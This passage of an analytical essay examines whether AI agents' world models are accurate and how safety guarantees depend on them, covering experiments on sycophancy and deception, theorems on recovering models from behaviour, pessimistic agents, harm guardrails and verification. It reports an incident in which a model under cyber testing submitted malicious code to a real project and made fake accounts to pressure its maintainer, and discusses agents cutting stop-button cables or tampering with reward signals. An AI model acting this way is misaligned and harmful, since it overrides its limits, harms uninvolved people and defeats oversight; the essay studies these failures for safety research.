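In the sycophancy experiment, simulated users made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between "agree" and "correct". The researchers prompted it to maximize a user satisfaction score and to look at what actually got rewarded. They ran each combination in a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates ten times, for 50 steps per run, and measured behaviour over the last ten steps.

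All six models behaved broadly as predicted. The median rate of sycophancy was close to zero when only corrections usually won approval, and the models agreed nearly all the time when only agreement usually won it. Results varied widely between runs when both usually won approval, and the models switched most often when neither did.

This fits the theory, but it would also fit a program with no model of users, such as one that repeats its last choice if the user approved and switches otherwise. That program switches on 80% of steps if both choices win approval 20% of the time, and on 20% of steps if both win approval 80% of the time. If corrections win approval 90% of the time and agreement 10%, it corrects the user 90% of the time. A learner with an accurate set of hypotheses could also keep agreeing if it rarely tried anything else.

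A sharper test would show a model plenty of evidence about both choices. Suppose the record contains 80 agreements, 56 of them approved, and 20 corrections, 18 of them approved. The restricted model would estimate $\theta$ at 0.58 and agree. A learner that can represent the two rates separately would estimate 70% approval for agreeing and 90% for correcting, and would correct the user. Researchers could also have the models predict the approval rate of the choice they had not been making. Xu and colleagues measured only choices, so they cannot tell a false belief from a short memory or a lack of exploration.

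The deception experiment tests beliefs even less directly. The models chose between exploiting a security flaw and reporting it, with the payoffs above, while the real chance of getting caught ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers set the models' beliefs through prompts. One prompt cast the model as a hacker who puts the risk below 10% and included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". Another set the believed risk above 90% and made safety the model's highest priority. A third instructed the model to use the observed frequency as its estimate, but to keep that estimate between 0.1 and 0.6.

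The models with the first prompt exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were certain to get caught. Those with the second almost never did, even when there was no risk. The third group exploited it less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely even when the risk was above 0.45.

The first two results show that instructions can outweigh evidence in the prompt. They don't show that the models held false beliefs, since a model with an accurate estimate of the risk could still have played the hacker because it was instructed to. The second prompt changed the model's goal as well as its stated belief. Xu and colleagues justify their method by citing research that treats learning from a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference. But their theorems are about limits on which hypotheses a model can represent, and a prompt doesn't impose such limits. The third group's behaviour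 may partly reflect its short memory, because after ten honest steps the record no longer contains any evidence of getting caught.

The experiments therefore show behaviour consistent with the theory's false world models, but they do not establish that any of the six models has a false world model. The sycophancy experiment is the better evidence because its prompt did not specify a belief.

### Building in pessimism

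Xu and colleagues propose that designers constrain what an agent can believe instead of only adjusting its rewards. They call this subjective model engineering. Developers might add a separate module that assesses risks and cannot output an estimate below a fixed minimum. They could also include more examples of failure and caution in the training data, or disable the parts of a network that represent a low chance of detection.

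The advantage is that such an agent could never come to believe that deception is safe, however many times it went undetected. But the minimum has to be high enough for the payoffs. With the payoffs above, an agent that puts the chance of getting caught at 0.9 stays honest. If the payoff for successful deception were 10,000 instead of 100, the same agent would expect $0.1\times10{,}000-0.9\times100=910$ from deceiving and 10 from honesty, so it would deceive. The chance of getting caught needed to keep it honest would have risen from 0.45 to about 0.99.

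A false belief about risk can also distort other decisions. Suppose the module never outputs a failure probability below 0.5, and the agent must choose between two ways of repairing a pump. One fails 2% of the time and the other 40%, but both look equally risky to the agent, so it picks the second if it is slightly cheaper. Training data full of failures might also make the agent distrust its supervisors. In the earlier off-switch example, the robot waited for the human only if it estimated the human's chance of judging correctly at above 0.6, so a low enough estimate would make it act without asking.

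More experience would not correct a fixed minimum, because the method prevents evidence from lowering the agent's estimates below it. Holtman's agents also plan with deliberately false assumptions, but these apply to specific parts of the planning world, such as whether the stop button works. A minimum on every risk estimate affects every decision that uses such an estimate. Penalizing deception directly, whether or not anyone detects it, would allow the estimates to become accurate, but the agent would still have to recognize that its plan was deceptive.

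## Must a capable agent have an accurate model, and can others read it?

Competence might guarantee an accurate model, even though experience doesn't. A drone that kept delivering pizzas after people had closed roads, moved addresses and renamed streets could hardly have a badly wrong map. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) formalizes this intuition by proving that any agent that does well enough under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. The proof also shows how to recover that model from the agent's choices.

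### The point where a choice switches

The theorem uses a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. An analyst knows the utility function and can intervene on any variable in the environment, for instance by fixing its value or flipping it from yes to no. The analyst can also mix interventions, applying each with a chosen probability. The agent knows the mixture and picks a policy for it. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that mixture.

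Levine illustrates the method with a choice between two treatments. To put numbers on it, suppose a doctor can't tell whether an infection is bacterial or viral. An antibiotic cures only the first kind and an antiviral drug only the second, and a cure is worth 1. On the doctor's ward, an infection is bacterial with probability $p$. The analyst leaves a share $\alpha$ of cases as they are and makes the rest viral, so the chance of a bacterial infection becomes $\alpha p$. A doctor with no regret prescribes the antiviral drug while $\alpha p$ is below 1/2 and the antibiotic once it is above, and so switches at

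$$\alpha^*=\frac{1}{2p}.$$

If the doctor switches at 0.625, $p$ must be 0.8. If $p$ were below 1/2, the doctor would never switch, and the analyst would have to mix in bacterial cases instead. The analyst can vaccinate the whole ward and repeat the test. If the doctor now switches at 0.75, vaccination has lowered the probability to about 0.67. Repeating this for other variables recovers the arrows and probabilities for every variable with a directed path to the utility, including those the agent never observes.

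Real agents have some regret. Suppose the doctor's is never more than $\delta$. The doctor switches at some $\alpha$, and the analyst reads off $q=1/(2\alpha)$. At the switch the doctor will prescribe either drug, so neither can be worse than the other by more than $\delta$. Their chances of a cure are $\alpha p$ and $1-\alpha p$, which differ by $|p/q-1|$. Therefore

$$|p-q|\le\delta q.$$

With a reading of 0.7 and regret of at most 0.05, $p$ is between 0.665 and 0.735. The general theorem has the same form. Its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, though the analyst may miss weak causal relationships. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a slightly wrong causal model can still find low-regret policies.

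The reading $q$ measures $P_A$, the model the doctor acts on. A doctor who believes the probability is 0.7 when it is really 0.8 switches at 0.714, and the analyst reads off 0.7. Only the limit on regret ties this reading to the true probability on the ward. Between 0.625 and 0.714, this doctor prescribes the wrong drug and loses up to 0.14, so a regret limit of 0.05 would have ruled out the mistake.

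The theorem assumes low regret and does not show that training will produce it. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data doesn't determine. Data on symptoms and diseases might fit equally well whether the diseases cause the symptoms or the symptoms cause the diseases, and an agent trained on that data alone can't guarantee low regret after every intervention.

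### Reading probabilities from goals

The first theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change any environment variable that affects the utility, as when a doctor's choice of drug doesn't change what kind of infection the patient has. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change the world. It assumes a Markov decision process without a reward, with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state and can reach every state from every other.

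The analyst changes the goal rather than the environment. A goal of depth $n$ is a sequence of up to $n$ steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent has failure rate $\delta$, its chance of success on every goal up to that depth is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest chance any policy could have.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an analyst wants to know how likely a robot is to open a sticky drawer with one pull. The robot will make 100 pulls. It must either first press a green button and then succeed at most $k$ times, or first press a red button and then succeed more than $k$ times. A capable robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. If its choice switches from red to green when $k$ reaches 70, the chance of success per pull is about 0.7.

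For any transition with true probability $P$, the error in the recovered probability $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

| True probability | Depth of goals | Failure rate | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its policy still determines an accurate model if the goals are long enough. When the failure rate is close to zero, the error shrinks faster as the goal length $n$ grows, roughly in proportion to $1/n$. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

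The bottom row matters for safety because the allowed error is more than four times the probability itself, so an agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible and still meet the bound. Richens and his co-authors note that an agent that has limited goals or sometimes fails need not learn very unlikely transitions.

They tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them more capable. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about their models. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This is encouraging because real agents will also fail at some goals. But the environment has $20\times5\times20=2{,}000$ transition probabilities,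 so getting one of them completely wrong would raise the average error by only 0.0005.

The second theorem also recovers less causal information than the first. If two variables change within the same time step, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one influences the other. An agent can therefore handle every goal without knowing the direction of influence, but incentives can depend on that direction even when the probabilities are the same.

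### Does competence cover the stop button?

For an agent that meets these assumptions, using one symbol for both its model and the true environment is a reasonable approximation with a known limit on the error. But the assumptions may leave out a stop button or a reward channel. This is an inference from the theorems and needs checking against each one.

The 2024 theorem recovers only variables that affect the utility. In the earlier example, the agent's shorter route crosses the stop button's cable. Suppose its utility counts only deliveries and nobody presses the button during the tests. One version of the agent puts the risk of cutting the cable at 0.3 and another puts it at 0. Both take the shorter route and have zero regret, so no test scored by deliveries alone can distinguish them.

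If people do press the button, the agent stops and its deliveries fall. The button then affects the utility, so an agent with low regret under every intervention has to model it. But those interventions include pressing the button and disconnecting its cable, and good performance in ordinary runs doesn't show that the agent would do well under them. The theorem also doesn't cover the agent's own effect on the cable, because it assumes that the agent's decisions don't change the environment variables that the utility depends on. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions that do, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

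The 2025 theorem covers the agent's effects on its environment and recovers every transition, but its other assumptions limit its use here. It requires every state to be reachable from every other, so the agent can't cut a cable that nobody will repair or enter a shutdown that nobody will reverse. The agent must also see the whole state, which rules out a cable hidden in a wall. To recover the chance that an action cuts the cable, the analyst has to give the agent goals that involve cutting it, and the agent has to be good at achieving them.

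Both theorems take the goal as known, but when an agent has a reward channel, success in tests may not reveal whether it pursues the task or the reward signal. Success also does not show what the agent expects to happen if it interferes with the signal.

An analyst could learn more by varying the penalty for cutting the cable. If the shorter route gains the agent 1, an agent that puts the risk at $q$ will switch to the longer route when the penalty reaches $1/q$, so a switch at about 3.3 would show that the agent puts the risk at 0.3. This requires an agent that can take on a new penalty without retraining, since retraining might also teach it about the cable and change the belief the analyst wanted to measure.

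### Behaviour that works without a model

Someone might object that a trained system has no separate model to be right or wrong. Richens and colleagues trace this view to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from cycles of perception and action. A system like that has only a policy, so it has no $P_A$ to identify.

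The two theorems provide a good reply because they make no assumptions about what is inside the agent. If its policy succeeds widely enough, an algorithm can calculate the transition probabilities from the policy alone, so the policy contains that information whether or not any part of the system looks like a model. This result is stronger than the older "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as showing that every good controller contains a model. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a policy that takes the same action in every state.

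However, the reply is limited. Levine notes that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally. Richens and his co-authors say that their result neither shows that the agent uses its model to plan nor supports deeper claims about what the agent knows. The method can also miss knowledge, because an agent with a good model may plan badly and fail too often for the method to work.

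Whether the recovered numbers describe the environment or the agent's model also depends on what is assumed about the agent. To recover the environment's true dynamics, $P_E$, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in the environment. They then show that if the agent instead acts nearly optimally according to its own model, $P_A$, the same algorithm estimates that model with the same error bound. The policy alone doesn't reveal which premise is true, so someone has to measure the environment independently to find out.

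Behaviour alone also can't reveal both a goal and a model. The doctor who switches at 0.714 may value all cures equally and believe that $p$ is 0.7. But a doctor who correctly believes that $p$ is 0.8 and values a viral cure a third more than a bacterial one would switch at the same point. Savage's theorem derives both beliefs and utilities from an agent's preferences, but it requires strict consistency, which Richens and colleagues say most current AI systems lack. They add that one can fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and may have learned nothing about its environment.

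Researchers can also look inside the system. In an experiment that Richens and Everitt describe, a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had learned an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the language model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training. This is better evidence than behaviour alone that the system uses a model. But it shows how the system represents the state of the board, and a stop-button argument also depends on what the system predicts its actions will do.

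### A replayed attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

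During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, a false model of the world might have caused the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the attack with simulated tools. They paused the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications to the summary it was using to track its work, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 clarifications.

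This test resembles the doctor's but varies the evidence instead of the mixture, and here the model never switched. Suppose the model gains $g$ from attacking, puts the chance that the maintainer is real at $r$, and gives harm to a real person a weight of $h$. It attacks whenever $g>rh$. It will attack if it is 99% sure the maintainer is real but gives harm no weight, or if it gives harm 50 times the weight of the gain but is only 1% sure the maintainer is real. The constant attack rate therefore doesn't show whether the model had a false belief or didn't care about the harm.

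The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs. The model evidently could read the summary and act on it. But the new section changed the model's instructions as well as its evidence, so the drop doesn't show that its belief about the maintainer changed.

The model's answers to direct questions suggest that it had the relevant information. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three of them showed a clear gap between answers and actions. An answer is also a kind of behaviour, and it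 may not reflect what guides the model during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have generalized better to direct questions than to difficult tasks.

There is also evidence for a false belief, or at least for reasoning that produces one. Asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often cited facts that proved nothing, such as a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have. All the clearly invalid justifications the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In runs with all 16 clarifications, the model gave that answer more often as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support it. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence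 about the cause is indirect and that they cannot verify the model's written reasoning.

If they are right, the agent's beliefs depend partly on its goal. A belief shaped by the goal could persist even when the agent has clear evidence against it, unlike the self-sustaining false beliefs discussed earlier. This dependence would also undermine attempts to infer the agent's model from its behaviour, because the probabilities an analyst recovered under one goal might change if the agent had another.

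Järviniemi and his co-authors also ran 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or less. But the later models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. An analyst who inferred the later models' beliefs from these runs might learn what they expect an attack to lead to during a test, but much less about what they expect when they think the target is real.

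## What would a guarantee about the real environment require?

In Holtman's car-factory simulation, the agent predicts the future by running a copy of the simulator that generates its universe, so $P_A$ and $P_E$ are equal by construction. Agents outside a simulation have no such copy, and neither experience nor competence ensures that their models are accurate. A safety result proved from $P_A$ therefore needs a further premise about $P_E$. This premise can bound the error of a single model or assume that the true environment is in a set of models.

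### From one-step errors to long-run values

Suppose an agent follows a policy for $H$ steps, with every reward between 0 and $R$. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the reward in its model differs from the true reward by at most $\varepsilon_r$, and the next-state distribution in its model differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon_p$ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

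Let $V_t$ be the real expected reward from step $t$ onward, and $\hat V_t$ the model's prediction of it. Writing $PV$ for the average of $V$ over next states drawn from $P$, the difference splits into three parts:

$$V_t-\hat V_t=(r-\hat r)+(P_E-P_A)\hat V_{t+1}+P_E(V_{t+1}-\hat V_{t+1}).$$

The first part is at most $\varepsilon_r$. The second is at most $\varepsilon_p$ times the range of $\hat V_{t+1}$, which is at most $(H-t-1)R$ because only $H-t-1$ rewards remain. The third is the same difference one step later. Adding up the first two parts over all steps gives

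$$|V_E(\pi)-V_A(\pi)|\le H\varepsilon_r+\frac{H(H-1)}{2}R\,\varepsilon_p.$$

Researchers call this the simulation lemma, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, derive it in this form. The transition error grows with the square of the horizon, while the largest possible return grows only in proportion to it. With $R=1$ and no reward error, the bound weakens as follows:

| Steps | Largest possible return | Bound with a one-step error of 0.01 | Bound with a one-step error of 0.001 |
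|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 4.95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 499.5 |

With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound becomes uninformative at 201 steps. Keeping the bound to 1% of the largest possible return over 1,000 steps would require a one-step error of about 0.00002. Discounting later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step doesn't help much, since with an error of 0.01 the bound for an endless task is still 99 out of a possible 100.

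The actual error can come close to the bound. Suppose every step after the first earns 1, but the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of falling into a state with no further reward. Over ten steps, the model's estimate of the policy's value is 0.438 too low, and the bound is 0.45.

In the earlier breakdown of an agent's loss, the two outer brackets measured the difference between model and world for each policy. The lemma bounds each bracket, so an agent that plans optimally in its model loses at most twice that bound.

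### A small error can reverse a ranking

Even a tiny error in the model can change which action an agent prefers. In the counterexample of Zhu and colleagues, action $a_0$ succeeds with probability $1/2$ in both the model and the world. Action $a_1$ succeeds with probability $1/2+\varepsilon/2$ in the model and $1/2-\varepsilon/2$ in the world. The model's total variation error is at most $\varepsilon$, but its ranking of the two actions is wrong however small $\varepsilon$ is.

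If success is worth 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent loses only 0.005 by choosing $a_1$. That is harmless if the agent's utility includes everything people care about. But if $a_1$ also disables a stop button that the agent's utility ignores, the lemma limits only the agent's loss, not the loss to people. Indifference methods are especially vulnerable to this problem because a small side benefit can determine whether the agent interferes with the button, as it did for Holtman's agent.

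A small *average* error is weaker still. Suppose cutting the button's cable accounts for one in 10,000 of the steps in a test, and the model is completely wrong about that action but right about all others. Its average error is 0.0001, but its error is 1 at the step where a plan cuts the cable. The exact form of the lemma weights errors by how often the policy encounters them in the real environment, and a new policy may encounter situations that were rare in the test data.

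High accuracy isn't necessary either. Zhu and colleagues describe a model that always mispredicts one feature of the next state, so its total variation distance from the true distribution is 1, the maximum. Since that feature never affects the reward, the model still gives the correct value for every policy.

They therefore certify individual comparisons instead of whole models. An agent has a reference behaviour and a candidate to replace it. Let $S$ be the candidate's estimated advantage, $B$ a bound on the model's error in that comparison, and $\xi$ a bound on the estimation error. The agent switches only if

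$$S-B-\xi>0.$$

If the bounds hold, the candidate really has the higher expected return. Otherwise the agent keeps the reference behaviour, and researchers can collect more evidence about promising candidates.

Getting a valid $B$ takes a lot of data. One method samples every action in every state $n$ times. By the paper's formula, certifying an advantage of 1 with 95% confidence requires $n$ to be about 5,700, or 360,000 samples in all, when there are 16 states, four actions, four steps and a perfect model. With twelve steps, the total rises to about 44 million. Halving the advantage to be certified quadruples the number of samples. The method also requires trying the dangerous actions, so certifying a claim about the cable this way means cutting it thousands of times.

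A less demanding method assumes that new requests resemble earlier ones and estimates $B$ from the model's errors on those earlier requests. In experiments on whether language-model agents called software tools correctly, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on one benchmark was 69% by itself, 22.5% when it always accepted revisions proposed with a world model, and 78% when it accepted only the revisions that passed the test. The assumption is reasonable for routine tool calls, but much less so for an agent's first opportunity to disable its own oversight.

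### Acting on the worst plausible model

An agent can keep many models and prepare for the worst of them, instead of limiting the error of one model. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Because such an agent avoids trying new things, it can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human.

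Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $E$ such an event. Let $\mu_E$ be an environment identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which the reward is 0 forever. With prior weights $w$, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},\qquad c_E=\frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}.$$

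Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. The posterior weight of the true environment is unlikely to fall far below its prior weight. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ therefore stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that causes $E$ has zero value in $\mu_E$, so the agent picks another action or asks the mentor. Leike and Hutter used the same kind of hell to trap an agent in a foolish policy, but here it discourages the agent from taking unprecedented actions.

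The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. It only has to be simple enough that some program in a chosen complexity class can recognize it from the history and the next action. Drilling into a wall for the first time could count as $E$, whether or not there is a cable behind the wall.

The theorem assumes realizability, so $w(\mu)$ must be positive, and $\mu_E$ must also be in the model class. The product $c_Ew(\mu)$ equals $w(\mu_E)$. If that is 1 in 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999. The theorem covers only events without a precedent, so if a mentor cuts a cable once, the guarantee no longer covers cable-cutting. It applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to repair a broken stop button.

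Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. They give no limit on how long this takes, and the agent is intractable except with very simple model classes.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A designer can also leave the agent unchanged and filter its actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail with its own theories of the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for a proposed action. The guardrail rejects the action if a cautious estimate of that probability exceeds a threshold. The guarantee depends on the guardrail's theories, so it doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be accurate.

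When data are independent and come from a fixed source, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After a finite amount of data, that theory's estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability, but the result doesn't show how much data is enough.

A second result allows data to depend on earlier events, as an agent's observations do. The guardrail keeps a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is never below the true probability of harm.

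Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 and give harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9. The posterior-weighted average harm probability is 0.077. With $\alpha=0.1$, the guardrail drops the third theory and its estimate is 0.1. But if the true theory had a prior weight of 0.2, the bound would be guaranteed to hold with a probability of only about 50%. Raising that probability to 95% requires $\alpha$ below 0.01, which brings the third theory back and raises the estimate to 0.9.

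Bengio and colleagues found the same trade-off in an experiment with ten actions, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. Explosions were frequent with $\alpha$ near 1, because the guardrail rarely blocked anything. The guardrail used 1,024 equally likely reward patterns, so a 95% guarantee would have required $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

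Both results require the true theory to have positive prior weight. Bengio and his co-authors remark that if it is missing and the data are independent, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But the harm estimate then comes from wrong theories, which may fit the data well and still be wrong about a rare accident.

A true theory of harm also has a rival theory that predicts whether harm will be *recorded*. Like the earlier hypotheses about reward and its signal, the two fit the data equally well until the recording fails, after which the rival fits better. Bengio and his co-authors suggest that if the true theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper, while both theories are still under consideration.

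### Sets of distributions instead of a prior

Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on learning theory and alignment, weakens the realizability assumption. An ordinary hypothesis gives exact probabilities for everything the agent might observe, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify a set of distributions and leave open which one applies. The agent evaluates an action by its lowest expected reward over the set.

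*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it. The paper's hypotheses assign each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. An environment is consistent with $M$ if its distribution always lies in $M(a)$, whatever has happened before. That distribution can vary from one step to the next, even in response to the agent.

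If $f^M(a)$ is the lowest expected reward in $M(a)$, the agent's regret over $T$ rounds is

$$T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb E_E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

in the worst environment consistent with $M$. Their Theorem 1 bounds this regret by the difficulty of the decision problem plus the errors of the agent's estimates. For repeated episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they get a bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ counts the episodes. The average shortfall per episode therefore goes to zero.

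This could help the assistant that never learned to consult its supervisor because both of its exact hypotheses were wrong. Suppose it also considers the hypothesis that it succeeds at least 50% of the time alone and at least 70% of the time after asking. That hypothesis is true, since the real rates are 60% and 80%. A learner with vanishing average regret must eventually succeed close to 70% of the time or more, so it cannot keep working alone, where it succeeds only 60% of the time.

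At least one hypothesis still has to be true, though it no longer has to be complete. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. A useful hypothesis has to rule something out, and it may be wrong to do so. For instance, the 70% hypothesis must hold after every possible history, so it is false if one of the assistant's actions can cut the supervisor off for good. The guarantee also allows serious mistakes during learning. Since the reward is a known function of actions and observations, a faked observation of success counts as success.

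Appel and Kosoy don't address computational efficiency. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents a first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent averages over hypotheses when it has grounds for assigning them probabilities, and otherwise assumes the worst case. In an environment where it lacked those grounds, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard agents.

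The three approaches assume different things about the environment:

| Approach | What has to be true of the environment | What follows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | It has positive prior weight, as does a copy where reward stops after the event | The agent probably never causes the event for the first time | Events with a precedent |
| Bound on harm | One theory with positive prior weight is correct, including about harm | The highest estimate among the kept theories is probably never too low | Safe actions that the guardrail blocks |
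| Infra-Bayesian learner | It always stays within the limits set by some hypothesis | Average reward approaches the best worst-case value | Harm during learning |

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a broader programme with three components. A world model describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*. In the terms used here, the verifier's result is about $P_M$.

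"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the proof covers every possible world. At level 1 the model is a learned black box. At level 3 human experts have fully audited it, and at level 4 there is a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells, and whether it is safe to drill into a wall depends on where the cables are.

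One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, in which case a valid proof would give false assurance. The first of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in the real environment with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million but only 37% if it is one in a thousand. The calculation is correct, but the verifier cannot establish that $\varepsilon$ is a valid bound, because that depends on $P_E$.

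Their second reply is that an AI system capable of seriously endangering humanity would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate enough models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous plan needs only one route to work, while a safety proof has to cover every route the system might take. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can check.

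The third reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the strongest of the three replies, because engineers can test or enforce an explicit assumption. The specification can require the system to stay within conditions where the model is known to be accurate, much as Holtman proposed confining an agent to a factory.

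The programme also doesn't need an exact model. It defines the model as one that covers all effects relevant to safety and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check them all. As in infra-Bayesianism, the real behaviour then only has to be in the set.

### Checking models against outcomes

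Current practice is far from such proofs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, survey 163 works and conclude that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. They trace errors through six stages: observations, memory, predicted dynamics, planning, action and feedback. For instance, a robot may lose track of a hidden obstacle, predict a clear path, choose it, and then react too late to stop. Testing only the robot's predictions would not reveal the delay.

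Information that is sufficient for a task may not be sufficient for safety. Some systems learn to predict only what helps them plan for reward. Two situations that look the same to such a system may differ in something that matters for safety, such as whether a cable lies across the route. Learned models also increasingly serve as evaluators, simulating how another system would behave. Wang and colleagues note that the value of this evidence depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system it evaluates, since a shared blind spot would hide the same error from both.

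Watching a system fail doesn't necessarily show what to fix. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a planner that considers only two of its three actions. Its model predicts that both will fail, so it takes the first and gets nothing. The model is at fault if the second action would have worked, and the planner is at fault if only the third would have. Both cases produce the same record, however many times the run is repeated. In their simulated tests, trying selected actions raised diagnostic accuracy from 50% to 100%.

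Test outcomes can also bound a failure rate without a world model. Dalrymple and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. With 95% confidence, its true rate is below about three interventions per million miles, provided the trips are independent and conditions stay the same. But they point out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, and the test miles contain no evidence about how the car would cope.
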